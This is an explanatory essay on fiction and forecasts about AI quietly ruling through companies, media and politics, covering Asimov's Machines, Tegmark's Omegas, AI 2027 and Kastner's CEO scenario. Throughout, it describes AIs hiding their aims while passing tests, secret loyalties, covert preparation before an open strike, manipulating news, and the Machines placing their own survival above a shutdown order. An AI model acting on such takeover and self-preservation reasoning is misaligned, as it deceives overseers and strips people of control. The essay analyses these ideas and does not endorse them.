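# Stories and scenarios in which an AI rules quietly through companies, media and politics

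## What does it mean for an AI to rule quietly?

Hidden rule means that an AI, or a small group of people using one, decides outcomes that human institutions appear to decide. Novelists, game designers and, more recently, AI researchers have written stories about it since at least 1950. In these stories, parliaments still vote and newspapers still appear. The people who run them keep the formal right to decide, but the AI or the group using it makes the real decisions.

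"The Evitable Conflict", the last story in Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), is an example. Great computers, the Machines, give directions for running the world economy. Stephen Byerley, the planet's chief official, believes that a society of powerful businessmen is ignoring those directions, and he wants to outlaw it. The robot expert Susan Calvin thinks the Machines allow for disobedience in advance and are already easing the society's members out of their posts without Byerley's knowledge.

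In stories of open conquest, such as James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984), machines wage war on people, and the survivors know who the enemy is. Under hidden rule there may be no fighting, and most people could not name the ruler.

### Fiction, thought experiment and forecast

Writers on hidden rule ask their readers for different kinds of belief. Asimov and Hideo Kojima both wrote fiction. In Kojima's video game *Metal Gear Solid 2* (2001), an American president reveals that a secret organisation, the Patriots, stages the country's democracy. A novelist or game designer has to make the plot coherent, but neither man offered his as a prediction.

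A thought experiment is an invented case that an author uses to pose a question. Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT, opened his book *Life 3.0* (2017) with one, which also appeared in the magazine Nautilus as *The Last Invention of Man*. In it, the Omegas, a team inside a technology company, secretly build an AI called Prometheus and use it to take over the world. Right after the tale, Tegmark asks whether "something remotely like the Omega story" could happen and whether the reader would want it to. He gives no date or probability. But the question matters only if the steps could roughly work, so readers have a reason to check them that they don't have with a novel.

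A scenario forecast is a dated, detailed story of the future, offered as plausible rather than as entertainment. The best known is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), which follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, to two endings, "race" and "slowdown". The writers say they aimed for "predictive accuracy", though they hope the events do not happen. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the decisions of governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 readers.

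AI 2027 is much less certain about events after 2026. Up to the end of that year, it mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. After that, the writers think events could plausibly run up to about five times slower or faster. In November 2025 they added that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual work), while their median estimates fell somewhat later. In the story, an AI starts to govern through human officials only in the last weeks of 2027, so all the hidden rule falls in the part where the writers describe themselves as guessing at the strategy of systems more capable than the best humans.

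Alex Kastner (2025), in *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, claims less. He wrote the scenario for the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and Kastner presents it as one plausible route among several. He reports his team's guesses for the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator: 2% to 20%, on condition that no AI takes over on its own account first. The condition matters, because it shuts out the race ending of *AI 2027* altogether. The story also rests on four stated assumptions:

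- AIs end up with the goals their developers intend.
- Nobody can confidently check which goals an AI has.
- One company and one country hold a commanding lead.
- The chief executive of that company wants power and takes the chance.

Kastner himself points out a tension between the first two, since it is hard to see how developers could reliably instil goals they cannot inspect. A later scenario, *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), drops the commanding lead and gives OpenBrain two rivals a month behind it.

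### Agents, misalignment and the intelligence explosion

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps, such as sending messages, buying things or running code. The early agents that Kokotajlo and colleagues describe can order a burrito or add up a month's expenses from a spreadsheet, and the later ones carry out AI research. Agents matter to stories of hidden rule because they can do some of the acting themselves, whereas a program that only answers questions needs a human to act on its answers.

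A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those its developers meant to give it. This can happen without ill will, because developers train a modern AI on examples and feedback rather than writing its behaviour line by line. A company can train an AI to follow a set of written rules, but it cannot yet inspect the AI's internals to confirm that it has adopted them. In *AI 2027*, training keeps reinforcing drives to gain knowledge and power along with the drive to finish research tasks. The resulting system behaves well whenever it recognises a test, while still pursuing its own goals.

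A secret loyalty is a different fault, in which training has given an AI a hidden disposition to serve one person or group. In Kastner's scenario, the chief executive has the loyalty trained in on purpose, and the training works as he intends.

Superintelligence means an AI much better than the best humans at every intellectual task. The argument for how it might arrive quickly goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Suppose that people build a machine that far surpasses any human at all intellectual work. Designing machines is intellectual work, so the machine could design a better machine than people can, that one could design a better one again, and so on. Good called the runaway result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided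 it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Even so, his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine soon.

His argument leaves out how fast the loop runs and where it stops. Kokotajlo and colleagues try to quantify this with the AI R&D progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a week of research with AI yields as much progress in algorithms as a week and a half without it. In the summary of *AI 2027*, the multiplier rises from 4, when AI writes code better than any person, to 2,000 for full superintelligence. Kokotajlo and colleagues accept that progress has a ceiling, though nobody knows how high it is. If ordinary research would hit hard limits after five to ten years, research at 100 times the speed would hit them after 18 to 37 days.

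In the newer stories, an intelligence explosion gives one group a large lead before outsiders understand what is happening. The explosion takes days or weeks in Tegmark's story about Prometheus and most of a year in *AI 2027*.

### Front companies and shell companies

A hidden ruler needs legal entities to act through. A shell company is a legal entity with little or no business of its own, used to hold assets or hide ownership. A front company is a working business whose real owner or purpose is hidden. A company's beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls it, whatever names are on its papers.

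The official definitions are a little narrower. They come from *Concealment of Beneficial Ownership* (2018), a joint report by the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, and the Egmont Group, a network of national financial intelligence units. The report defines a shell as a company with no independent operations, significant assets, ongoing business or employees, and a front as a fully functioning company that disguises illicit finance. In the stories, the companies' money may be legal, and what they hide is who owns them.

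The FATF and Egmont Group analysed 106 cases of concealed ownership and found that shell companies were a key feature, while front companies appeared less often. Fiction tends to use fronts more than shells. Tegmark writes of "shell companies", but many of the Omegas' businesses have staff and customers, which makes them fronts. Unlike a bare shell, a front can earn money, publish news and hire scientists, but it also needs employees, who may start to wonder who owns it.

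Shell companies are common enough that one controlled by an AI could go unnoticed. BNN Bloomberg's *Financial crime watchdog calls for countries to come clean on shell companies* (2025) cites a 2023 study by the ratings firm Moody's, which found that nearly 20 million of 472 million registered companies, about 4%, had at least one feature that could indicate a shell. Such a feature is not proof, and many shells are lawful.

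### Does the AI rule, or do people rule through it?

Asimov's Machines decide for themselves, and so does the AI in the race ending of *AI 2027*. Tegmark's Omegas and Kastner's chief executive are people who use an AI as a tool. Humans also rule in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, where the superintelligence answers to a committee of company leaders and government officials.

It can be hard to tell whether a person is ruling through an AI or the AI is ruling through the person. The Omegas keep Prometheus off the internet because they cannot be sure how its goals will develop. Yet they take its advice on which politicians to flatter and whom to bribe, and they follow a growth plan that none of them could have written. Kastner concedes that, from outside, a man who rules through a loyal AI looks basically identical to one whose AI is humouring him until it can turn on him. The man himself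 is no better able than anyone else to tell which is happening.

The difference matters for prevention. Kastner thinks an appropriately concerned government could stop insiders from planting secret loyalties, and that this would be considerably easier than preventing misalignment. His remedies include close oversight of employees, which does little good if the AI acquired its goals by accident, and an arrangement in which no single person or AI understands the whole security system.

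### Is the secret the AI's existence, its aims or its control?

The Omegas hide the existence of Prometheus. In *AI 2027*, officials talk for hours a day to Agent-5, the AI that takes power, and the public later gets access as well, but Agent-5 keeps its aims secret. Asimov's Machines hide neither their existence nor their purpose, which is to protect humanity, but people do not grasp how far the Machines' control reaches.

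These secrets take different amounts of work to keep. Anyone who hides an AI's existence has to keep explaining away the computers, the electricity, the income and the staff. An AI with hidden aims needs none of that cover, but it must pass every test its developers think of. Hidden control may take the least work, because it can last as long as people treat the AI's directions as advice. Evidence that exposes one kind of secret may not expose another. A journalist who traced a data centre to the Omegas could wreck their plan, but the same discovery would not expose the AI's aims in *AI 2027*, where everybody already knows where the data centres are.

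People can also learn part of the secret as a story goes on. They first joke about the dominance of Kastner's chief executive and later accept it as fact, but they never learn about the loyalty he planted in the AIs. By late 2029 in *AI 2027*, people know that the AIs could overpower them but see no sign that the AIs want to.

### Is hidden rule the end, or a stage before force?

Nothing in Asimov's story suggests that the Machines will ever drop the pretence that humans are in charge. Calvin thinks they keep quiet because knowing the truth would hurt people's pride and make them unhappy. Kastner leaves open whether Congress and the president will survive as figureheads far into the future, or whether the chief executive will tire of the charade and take formal power too.

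Other writers treat the quiet period as preparation. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), divides the possible takeover he describes into four phases. Researchers build an AI that can help improve itself, the AI becomes the main force behind its own improvement, it prepares covertly while pretending to be nice, and then it acts openly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, argues in *What's an example of how ASI takeover could occur?* that a superintelligence has every reason not to alarm anyone until it is confident that a first strike would succeed.

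In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 reasons this way at the end of 2027. It could plausibly launch a coup, but people might still manage to switch it off, so it works through the existing politicians instead. About two and a half years later, its successor kills all humans. An AI that reasons this way stays quiet only while humans can still stop it, whereas the Machines' reason for staying quiet is permanent. People living through the quiet period would have trouble telling whether it was temporary or permanent, and in *AI 2027* they become more trusting with each uneventful week.

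The table compares the main works on these points.

| Work | Author | Year | Who rules | What is hidden | Main channel of control | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Evitable Conflict" | Asimov | 1950 | The Machines | How far their control reaches | Directions for the economy | The Machines stay in charge; their opponents lose their posts |
| *Metal Gear Solid 2* | Kojima | 2001 | The Patriots, an organisation with AIs at its disposal | That anyone rules behind the elected government | Staged politics and control of information | One AI is lost; the Patriots remain at large |
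| Opening tale of *Life 3.0* | Tegmark | 2017 | The Omegas, through Prometheus | The AI's existence and the ownership of its companies | Front companies, news channels and elections | A single power runs the planet; its plan stays open |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Kokotajlo and colleagues | 2025 | A misaligned AI and its successor | The AI's aims | Advice to officials | The AI kills all humans in 2030 |
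| *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* | Kastner | 2025 | The chief executive of an AI company | The AIs' secret loyalty to him | AIs in government, the armed forces and social media | The president becomes a figurehead, perhaps for good |

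## How do Asimov's Machines steer an economy that people think they run?

"The Evitable Conflict" first appeared in the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction* in June 1950. The story is almost entirely conversation. The head of the world government asks four regional officials about some small economic faults, then discusses the faults with the robot expert Susan Calvin. Later summaries differ on the Machines' goals, so this account follows Asimov's text.

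In 2052, nations have merged into four Regions (Eastern, Tropic, European and Northern) with 3.3 billion people, and Stephen Byerley is finishing his second term as World Co-ordinator. Each Region has a Machine, a huge robot brain without a body, which takes in economic data and gives directions to factories, mines and farms. Firms still have owners and boards, but Byerley says ownership hardly matters because owners use their property as the Machines direct. They do so voluntarily, because they believe it is the wisest course.

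The four Vice-Co-ordinators under Byerley have only the formal right to decide. Ching Hso-lin in Shanghai, who is responsible for half of humanity, cheerfully admits that his job is largely a sinecure. Lincoln Ngoma, who runs the Tropics, calls his Machine a labour-saving device that his people could do without, though he also says they do what it tells them. Madame Szegeczowska in Geneva assumes that Europe's Machine will always advise Europe to remain an economic appendage of the North, and she doesn't mind. Hiram Mackenzie in Ottawa, who knows more robotics than the other three, thinks of the Machine as a tool that relieves people of the burden of calculation.

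### The faults and their victims

The faults that worry Byerley are tiny. World Steel's surplus, for example, would cover only a few days of world demand. He worries because the Machines should not make mistakes at all, and because he thinks a loss of faith in them could bring back war. On a tour of the Regions, he finds that the people involved in the faults keep turning out to be members of the Society for Humanity, an association of powerful men who oppose the Machines.

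| Region | Fault | Link to the Society | What happens to the people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern | An iodine plant goes into receivership after a more efficient rival opens in the same city | Its manager, Rama Vrasayana, is a member | He works as an engineer at the rival plant, with less pay and responsibility |
| Tropic | The Mexican Canal falls two months behind after a cave-in | The engineer in charge, Francisco Villafranca, is a member | He refuses a lower post and quits |
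| European | Mercury production drops at Almaden | At least one man at the Northern firm that runs the mines is a member | The firm is selling the mines to a Spanish group |
| Northern | World Steel produces 20,000 long tons too much | Five of its directors are members | Calvin expects them to lose their grip on the industry |

Byerley works through the possible causes. The Machines could be broken, but Vincent Silver, the research director of the firm that built them, says they correct themselves and cannot be wrong. He also says that no human could check. Mathematicians designed a brain to help them calculate a more complicated one, used that one to calculate the next, and reached the Machines after ten steps. (This is close to the loop that I. J. Good described 15 years later.) Somebody could also be feeding the Machines false data, but Mackenzie rules that out because a Machine rejects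 any figure that conflicts with the rest of its data, such as an average July temperature of 57°F in Iowa. Byerley has also asked the Machine about the steel surplus, and it replied, "The matter admits of no explanation."

The remaining explanation is disobedience, and Byerley concludes that members of the Society are ignoring the Machines' good advice to discredit them. He plans to outlaw the Society, remove its members from every responsible post and make applicants for executive and technical jobs swear that they don't belong to it. He concedes that this would mean giving up some civil liberties.

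Calvin thinks Byerley is wrong to blame disobedience for the faults, because the Machines allow for it in advance. If the Machines aren't broken, misinformed or thwarted, she reasons, the faults must be intentional. The Machines are using them to ease their enemies out of positions where they could do damage.

Calvin is more confident than her evidence justifies, because both theories predict that members of the Society will do badly, whether they ignored good advice or received bad advice. Two details favour her version. Villafranca insists that he followed the Machine's advice and that it gave a different answer when others later reran his data. The Machine also failed to warn Vrasayana to modernise his plant, which surprised Ching.

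But Ching also has a more ordinary explanation, which is that more complicated systems go wrong more often. Waste in his Region has risen from roughly 0.001% of turnover in the Machine's first years to just under 0.1%, while the yeast industry that feeds the East has grown twentyfold. Calvin can dismiss this explanation only by relying on Silver's assurance that the Machines don't make mistakes, and Silver admits that nobody can check. She calls her own theory a guess, though one based on a lifetime's experience with robots. It implies that Byerley will run into trouble at every turn if he moves against the Society, but the story ends before he tries.

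### From protecting a person to protecting humanity

Roger Clarke, who writes on information technology, quotes Asimov as saying he had grown tired of stories in which robots destroy their creator. Asimov gave his own robots three built-in Laws. A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First Law. It must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with the first two.

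Calvin argues that the Machines work for everybody rather than for any one person, so they apply the First Law to humanity as a whole. Unlike a household robot that follows the original Law, a Machine can therefore harm one man to help others, provided that the harm is minimal and the benefit is larger. This is why Vrasayana loses his plant but gets another job.

The widened Law also gives the Machines' own survival a higher priority. Calvin argues, with Byerley agreeing at each step, that economic dislocation harms humanity most, that the destruction of the Machines is the most likely future cause of dislocation, and that a Machine must therefore protect itself first in order to protect humanity. An ordinary robot ranks self-preservation below both human safety and obedience, but a Machine's self-preservation falls under the First Law and so outranks obedience. By the same reasoning, a Machine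 could disregard a shutdown order even from the World Co-ordinator.

The Law also requires the Machines to keep their control secret, because hurting people's pride counts as a harm. Calvin therefore reads the Machine's odd reply about the steel as a refusal to admit an explanation, not a claim that none existed.

Later readers have described the Machines as more eager for power than the story does. According to a March 2026 article in Deseret News, the Machines decide that they must take control of humanity to protect it. In *Perfect Servants*, a comparison of robot stories, Stoddard (2006) writes that the Machines think their own survival and growing control over the economy are best for humanity. Both readings have some basis, since Calvin says that the Machines are now conducting humanity's future, but she describes no decision to seize power. People handed the economy over long ago because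 the results were good, and the Machines are removing the few people who might take it back.

### Advice that already allows for disobedience

Calvin says that a Machine can judge "exactly how much and in what direction" an executive will depart from its advice. She gives no figures, but suppose that the Machine's target for a factory is 100 units, and the manager always delivers 10% less than it advises. The Machine advises 111 units, and the manager delivers 99.9, almost exactly the target, while thinking he has defied the Machine.

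Disobeying more doesn't help him. If he starts to hold back 20%, the Machine notices and advises 125, which gives 100 again. If he switches to producing 10% more than it advises, it advises 91. In general, the Machine divides its target by the fraction of its advice that the manager will carry out, so it can correct for any steady disobedience.

The trick works only if the manager reacts to the advice in some way. If he decides to make 90 units whatever the Machine tells him, he is perfectly predictable, but no advice will get him to make 100. The Machine would have to get the missing 10 from another factory, which it can do because it advises the other factories too.

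Unpredictable defiance causes the Machine more trouble. Suppose the manager's shortfall varies at random, with every value from 0 to 20% equally likely, and the Machine still advises 111 units. He would deliver between 89 and 111, still about 100 on average, but the Machine could no longer count on any single delivery. It could keep larger stocks to cover the variation, at some cost, or replace him with a steadier manager.

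One erratic manager hardly matters in a large economy. If a hundred managers vary their deliveries independently, the high deliveries would largely offset the low ones, and the total would usually fall within 1% of the intended 10,000. But if all hundred secretly agree to hold back 20% in the same month, the total drops to 8,880, about 11% short, and the Machine detects the shortfall too late. The next month, they could deliver in full and produce a glut.

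This would explain why the Machines act against the Society for Humanity when they can compensate for any one member, though Calvin doesn't make the argument. The Society has few members, but they run factories and industries, and they meet at an annual conference in New York. If they acted together without warning, they could do what no single disobedient manager can. It would also make sense to break up such a group early, while the Machines can still learn its habits.

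### Could the Machines know enough?

To work out what a factory should deliver, a Machine needs information about what everyone can make and what everyone wants. Economists were already arguing about whether any planner could get this information when Asimov was writing. In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist state could not plan rationally. Without markets in machinery and raw materials, he said, there would be no real prices for them, and planners could not tell which way of making something wasted least. Oskar Lange, a Polish economist, answered in the 1930s that planners could set prices by trial and error, raising them where goods ran short and lowering them where goods piled up.

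Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the facts needed to run an economy are always scattered among many people, such as a shipper who knows which steamers are about to sail half empty. Much of this knowledge changes quickly and never gets into statistics. Prices let people act on one another's knowledge without collecting it. If a tin mine fails, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers all over the world use less of it without hearing about the mine.

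Asimov gives Mackenzie an example that could have come from Hayek. Cotton buyers grade a bale by pulling out a tuft, feeling it, listening to it crackle and perhaps touching it with their tongues. They can't explain how they reach a judgement, and no chemist knows exactly what they are testing. The Machine cannot replace them because nobody knows what data to feed it. Ngoma has a cruder example, a labour shortage in Mexico that arose because no one had thought to tell the Machine that the workers wanted women nearby. Both men tell these stories to excuse small errors, though Hayek would have expected large ones.

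Some advocates of planning thought that faster computers would settle the matter. In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), Lange wrote that he could now put his equations into a computer and have the answer in under a second. In *Towards a New Socialism* (1993), Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell pointed out that the calculation is far smaller than it looks, because each of an economy's millions of products directly uses only a small number of the others. They concluded that the computers of their day could balance a plan for a whole country. This is a good reply to the complaint that planners have too many equations to solve, but a weaker one to the problem of the cotton buyers, whose knowledge isn't in the equations.

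Modern AI might be able to learn to grade cotton as the buyers do without anyone stating the rule, given enough photographs and measurements of cotton along with the buyers' grades. Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025) that AI favours central control because it makes local knowledge easier to record and pass on, and lets a central office process more of it. Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela had taken Hayek's side in *On the Feasibility of Technosocialism* (2023). They argue that more computing power doesn't solve the problem, because people produce much of the relevant knowledge by buying, selling and competing, and it can't be collected before they do.

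This last objection only partly applies to the Machines, because they don't abolish the market. Vrasayana loses his plant to a competitor, and the firm at Almaden sells out to another group of investors. Since their world still has firms, sales and insolvency, the Machines can learn from prices as well as from reports. A lot in the text still supports Stoddard's reading of the story as a defence of the planned economy, with robots supplying the computing power that would make socialism work.

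Near-perfect planning still looks like the least believable part of the story, but hidden rule needs much less knowledge. To get rid of Villafranca, a Machine has to know that he belongs to the Society and will rely on the Machine's figures for the canal, but not the best use of every ton of steel on Earth. An economy with ordinary levels of waste would make the job easier, since one more late canal would surprise nobody. Byerley becomes suspicious only because his economy runs so well that a surplus of a few days' steel stands out.

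### What if the Machines are wrong about what is good?

Calvin is happy to leave the goal to the Machines. She says humans don't know what their ultimate good is. It might be a farming society with fewer people, complete urbanisation, a society of castes, or anarchy. The Machines will take humanity there, preferably without telling people, who would fight the change. Byerley finds this horrible. Calvin answers that it may be wonderful, since it means the end of war.

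Her optimism assumes that the widened Law leads to a world people would like to live in. Jack Williamson had already imagined the opposite in "With Folded Hands" (1947), where robots called humanoids must serve and obey people and guard them from harm. Stoddard points out that these rules are nearly the same as Asimov's. But the humanoids forbid cooking because kitchens contain knives, and novels because they are about unhappy people. When the hero refuses to sign over his property, he goes bankrupt, and a bank that the humanoids now run takes his business. They operate on the brains of people who resist. A machine powerful enough to fully carry out an instruction to prevent harm can leave people with very little they are allowed to do.

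The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem objected to the Laws in *Robots in Science Fiction*. He held that intelligence includes the ability to change one's own programme to pursue goals one has set, so nobody could build a robot that was both truly intelligent and guaranteed harmless for ever. If he is right, the Machines' good behaviour up to 2052 doesn't guarantee that they will behave well afterwards. The objection applies especially to this story because the Machines went through ten rounds of design, and Silver's mathematicians, who can't inspect their reasoning, can't confirm that the First Law remained intact through all ten.

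Having four Machines gives less protection than it might seem. Calvin explains that each one bases its decisions partly on the assumption that the other three are right, so a fault in one would spread to all of them. They also appear to agree completely about what humanity needs. Szegeczowska says that Europe's Machine will always recommend dependence on the North, which makes sense if it aims to benefit the whole world. If each Machine aimed to benefit only its own region, Byerley would be dealing with four rivals that controlled the data. Europe's Machine might then recommend something else, and would have a reason to mislead the other three about European output.

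Even if the goal is good, the people whom the Machines push aside have no effective way to object. Andrew Sorota's 2025 essay *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* stresses that they will never learn why their plans failed or how to seek redress. Villafranca does complain, but his superiors reasonably assume that he is making excuses, because the Machine's second answer contradicts him. Sorota, who heads research at the office of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, thinks the likelier danger today is less dramatic than a plot by machines: people get used to letting AI decide, and officials stop overruling it. He thinks even a perfectly clear explanation wouldn't be enough, because the decision would still be imposed.

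His reading fits the four Vice-Co-ordinators better than the Machines' victims. Byerley says the Machines cannot enforce obedience. They depend on people continuing to trust them, and Ching and Ngoma would probably follow their advice even if it had no secret purpose.

### A robot in office

The Machines hold no office, but Byerley does, and he may be a robot himself. In "Evidence" (*Astounding*, 1946), the story just before "The Evitable Conflict" in *I, Robot*, he is a lawyer running for mayor. Francis Quinn, a political fixer who never runs for office, notices that nobody has ever seen Byerley eat, drink or sleep. Quinn suspects that the real Byerley was crippled in a car accident, built a robot in his own likeness and sent it out to pursue a career in his place.

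Proving that Byerley is a robot is very hard. Calvin explains that breaking one of the three Laws would show that he is human, but keeping them would prove nothing, because a very good man would behave the same way. Byerley also uses the law to avoid being X-rayed. When an official arrives with a warrant to search his home, Byerley points out that a robot cannot own property, so by serving a warrant that calls the house his, the official has already recognised him as a human being with a right to privacy.

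Byerley's campaign then quietly spreads the rumour that he is unable to hit a man. At a public speech a heckler dares Byerley to hit him, and Byerley does. Calvin declares Byerley human, and he wins the election. Afterwards she tells him privately that a robot could hit what looks like a person without breaking the First Law if the target were also a robot. She never finds out for certain whether Byerley is a robot, and he eventually has his body atomised, which leaves no evidence.

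This hidden rule differs from the Machines' because voters know who governs them and can vote him out, though they may be wrong about whether he is human. Calvin would prefer a robot in office, because it could not be corrupt or tyrannical. She says it would also step down after a decent term without revealing itself, because people would be hurt to learn that a robot had ruled them. She applies the same reasoning to the whole economy in her argument about pride in "The Evitable Conflict."

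The Machines disappear from Asimov's later books. The reviewer at Asimov Reviews finds the story hard to fit into his main future history, which has no Earth under Machine rule, and supposes that the Machines must have switched themselves off for humanity's sake. The reviewer wishes R. Daneel Olivaw had been sensible enough to do the same.

Daneel is a robot who looks human and survives for some 20,000 years. In *Robots and Empire* (1985) he adopts the widened First Law as a "Zeroth Law" that overrides the other three. By the time of *Prelude to Foundation* (1988) he is living as Eto Demerzel, chief minister to the emperor of the galaxy, and he can sense and nudge human emotions. He wants a young mathematician, Hari Seldon, to develop psychohistory, a way of predicting the behaviour of very large populations. To bring this about, he makes Seldon hide from Demerzel while also posing as a journalist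 named Chetter Hummin, who befriends Seldon, warns him about Demerzel and chooses his hiding places. Seldon works out only at the end that Demerzel and Hummin are the same robot.

Daneel needs psychohistory because the Zeroth Law has proved hard to apply. A robot can see whether a person is hurt, but it can't see whether a policy will hurt humanity over centuries. Calvin assumed that the Machines could work this out. Psychohistory also has two conditions that the hundred managers would recognise. It works only for huge numbers of people, whose individual quirks cancel out, and only if those people don't know the predictions, since knowing might change their behaviour.

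## How do later novels, games and television give a hidden AI its companies and its press?

Asimov's Machines don't need to own a company or a newspaper, because business owners everywhere already follow the Machines' advice. In later stories, people haven't agreed to follow an AI's advice, so a hidden AI has to find its own money, get people to act for it and influence what the public hears. Four works show different ways of doing this: the video game *Metal Gear Solid 2* (2001), Ian McDonald's novel *River of Gods* (2004), Daniel Suarez's novel *Daemon* (2006) and the American television series *Person of Interest* (2011–2016).

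### An AI that decides what people remember

For most of *Metal Gear Solid 2*, the player controls Raiden, a young soldier who takes his orders by radio from a colonel. Terrorists are holding the American president on Big Shell, an offshore plant that is supposedly cleaning up an oil spill near New York. The plant hides Arsenal Gear, an armed fortress that carries an AI named GW. The Patriots, the secret organisation that stages American politics, built the fortress under the plant and want GW to sift the world's digital information and decide what survives. Game Developer's *What Metal Gear Solid 2 Teaches Us About The Information Age* describes control of this "chaotic sea of information" as the fortress's ultimate purpose.

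GW has no business of its own and doesn't need one, because the Patriots control the American state. They can build a fortress with public money and pass off the building site as an environmental clean-up.

Near the end of the game, the AI defends the plan to Raiden in the voices of the colonel and Raiden's girlfriend, Rose. It argues that digital storage keeps everything, including rumours, misinterpretations and slander, and that this junk will slow social progress. When Raiden calls the plan censorship, the AI replies that it proposes "not to control content, but to create context". MetaFilter's *FISSION MAILED* reproduces part of the exchange.

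If a report said that a minister had accepted bribes, a censor would delete it. An AI that creates context could instead leave it online, rank it below fifty livelier stories and surround it with articles that question the witness. The Spinoff's *How a video game predicted the hellscape of today's internet* still describes the plan as a form of censorship, which seems fair, since the AI means to stop some ideas from spreading. But this form is harder to catch, because readers may notice that an article has vanished but can't see the order in which the articles would otherwise have appeared.

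Raiden is himself a helper who doesn't know who he works for. He thinks he belongs to an army special-forces unit, but the colonel on his radio is a simulation. He begins to suspect this when a virus prepared by Emma Emmerich, one of GW's programmers, damages the AI and the colonel starts talking nonsense. Raiden realises he has never met the colonel in person.

Olga Gurlukovich knows she is working for the Patriots, who hold her child to make her obey. Solidus Snake, the former president who leads the terrorists, believes he is rebelling against the Patriots, but they have arranged his revolt as part of an exercise called S3. Raiden first hears S3 means "Solid Snake Simulation", a method for turning a recruit into a copy of a famous soldier. As Kotaku Australia recounts, the AI later tells him the letters stand for "Selection for Societal Sanity". It has been testing whether it can make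 people behave as planned by controlling their circumstances and what they know.

Even after Raiden learns the truth, he has to fight Solidus as the AI intends, because his own death would also kill Olga's child. Many conspiracy stories end when the conspiracy is exposed, but Raiden knows nearly everything and still has no better choice.

The game is less clear about who the Patriots are. In an early design document, *Metal Gear Solid 2 Grand Game Plan*, Kojima (1999) listed artificial intelligence among his themes and described it as "the Patriots' mentality controlling America". In the finished game, the voices on the radio tell Raiden that they aren't human. His allies then obtain the names of the twelve committee members who supposedly run the Patriots, and find that all twelve apparently died about a hundred years ago. A sequel, *Metal Gear Solid 4* (2008), makes it clear that AIs are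 in charge.

### A soap opera, an investment firm and a politician

*River of Gods* is set in 2047, when India has split into rival states that are running short of water. The law bans any AI that can pass as human, and officers called Krishna Cops hunt down and destroy those that break this limit. A few far exceed it. In his Strange Horizons review, Mark Teppo describes these "Generation Three" AIs as more than twenty thousand times above the human baseline, with minds spread across the world's networks.

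In Ian McDonald's novel *River of Gods*, one of the hidden AIs has grown out of *Town and Country*, the favourite soap opera of the state of Bharat. AIs play the characters. According to Boing Boing's *Ian McDonald's brilliant new novel, River of Gods* (2004), each AI also plays the actor who supposedly plays the character, and magazines follow these actors' quarrels, affairs and marriages. The soap therefore generates its own celebrity news. Editors print the gossip because readers buy it, so nobody has to bribe or threaten them.

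The soap also gives its AIs some protection from the law, because a government that shut it down would have to explain itself to millions of viewers. Other countries have signed strict limits on AI under American pressure. The reviewer Markus notes in *Ian McDonald – River of Gods* (2013) that Bharat has not signed, and sets its own limits slightly higher than the rest of the world so that the show can continue.

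The AIs invest through Odeco, a secretive firm that helps Ranjit Ray, head of the energy company Ray Power, build a particle collider. Ray Power hopes to draw energy from other universes, while the AIs want to escape into one, where no Krishna Cop can follow. Odeco's money gets them engineers, land and a respectable reason for the project, and the engineers can do the work well without knowing that the AIs want it too. Ray's son Vishram, a stand-up comedian until he inherits his part of the business, has to find out who has been paying for the collider.

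The politician is N. K. Jivanjee, a Hindu nationalist who opposes Bharat's government. He leaks information to Najia Askarzadah, a young reporter who wants to witness historic events. The leaks help bring down Shaheen Badoor Khan, the prime minister's private secretary, over his involvement with Tal, a designer on *Town and Country* who has had surgery to become neither male nor female. The scandal leads to the prime minister's assassination and the fall of the government, and mobs attack Muslims and people like Tal. Najia eventually learns that Jivanjee is a role played by the AI behind the soap.

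This AI hardly needs to lie about anything except who Jivanjee is. Khan really does have a secret, the reporter really is ambitious, and Jivanjee's followers already had their hatreds. The AI chooses which true story to release and when, and relies on people to react to it.

The AI wants drama more than power. Teppo quotes a passage in which Najia decides that it dug up her childhood out of curiosity, because it "wanted the drama of the real". An AI made of stories may simply see a falling government as a better plot. This motive doesn't make it much safer, since the prime minister still dies.

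Several characters each discover part of the secret. Vishram Ray traces the money, Najia finds out about the politician, and a Krishna Cop named Nandha hunts the AIs. None of them knows enough to explain what is happening until their stories meet in the last part of the book.

### Hiring people one task at a time

The Daemon in Suarez's novel is far less intelligent than these AIs. Before dying of brain cancer, the game designer Matthew Sobol wrote it as a program that watches for particular events and responds with actions he prepared. The publication of his obituary activates it, and it begins by killing two programmers who unwittingly helped write it. The police soon identify Sobol as the man responsible, but because he is dead, they can't arrest him, question him or make a deal with him.

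The Daemon recruits people by offering them what they lack. Brian Gragg, an identity thief and keen gamer, gets an invitation to something important after he solves a hidden level in one of Sobol's games. Charles Mosely, a convicted killer, gets a transfer to an easier prison, then his freedom and a new name. Anji Anderson, a television reporter, has just lost her job after years of trivial stories. The Daemon gives her serious ones, which it chooses to suit itself.

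Recruits communicate through the Darknet, a private network that works much like an online game, with tasks to complete and ranks to earn. Dividing the work into tasks means that few people need to understand the whole plan. For example, a mechanic can convert a car to drive itself without ever learning whether it will carry passengers or run someone over. Dividing the work also makes each recruit easy to replace.

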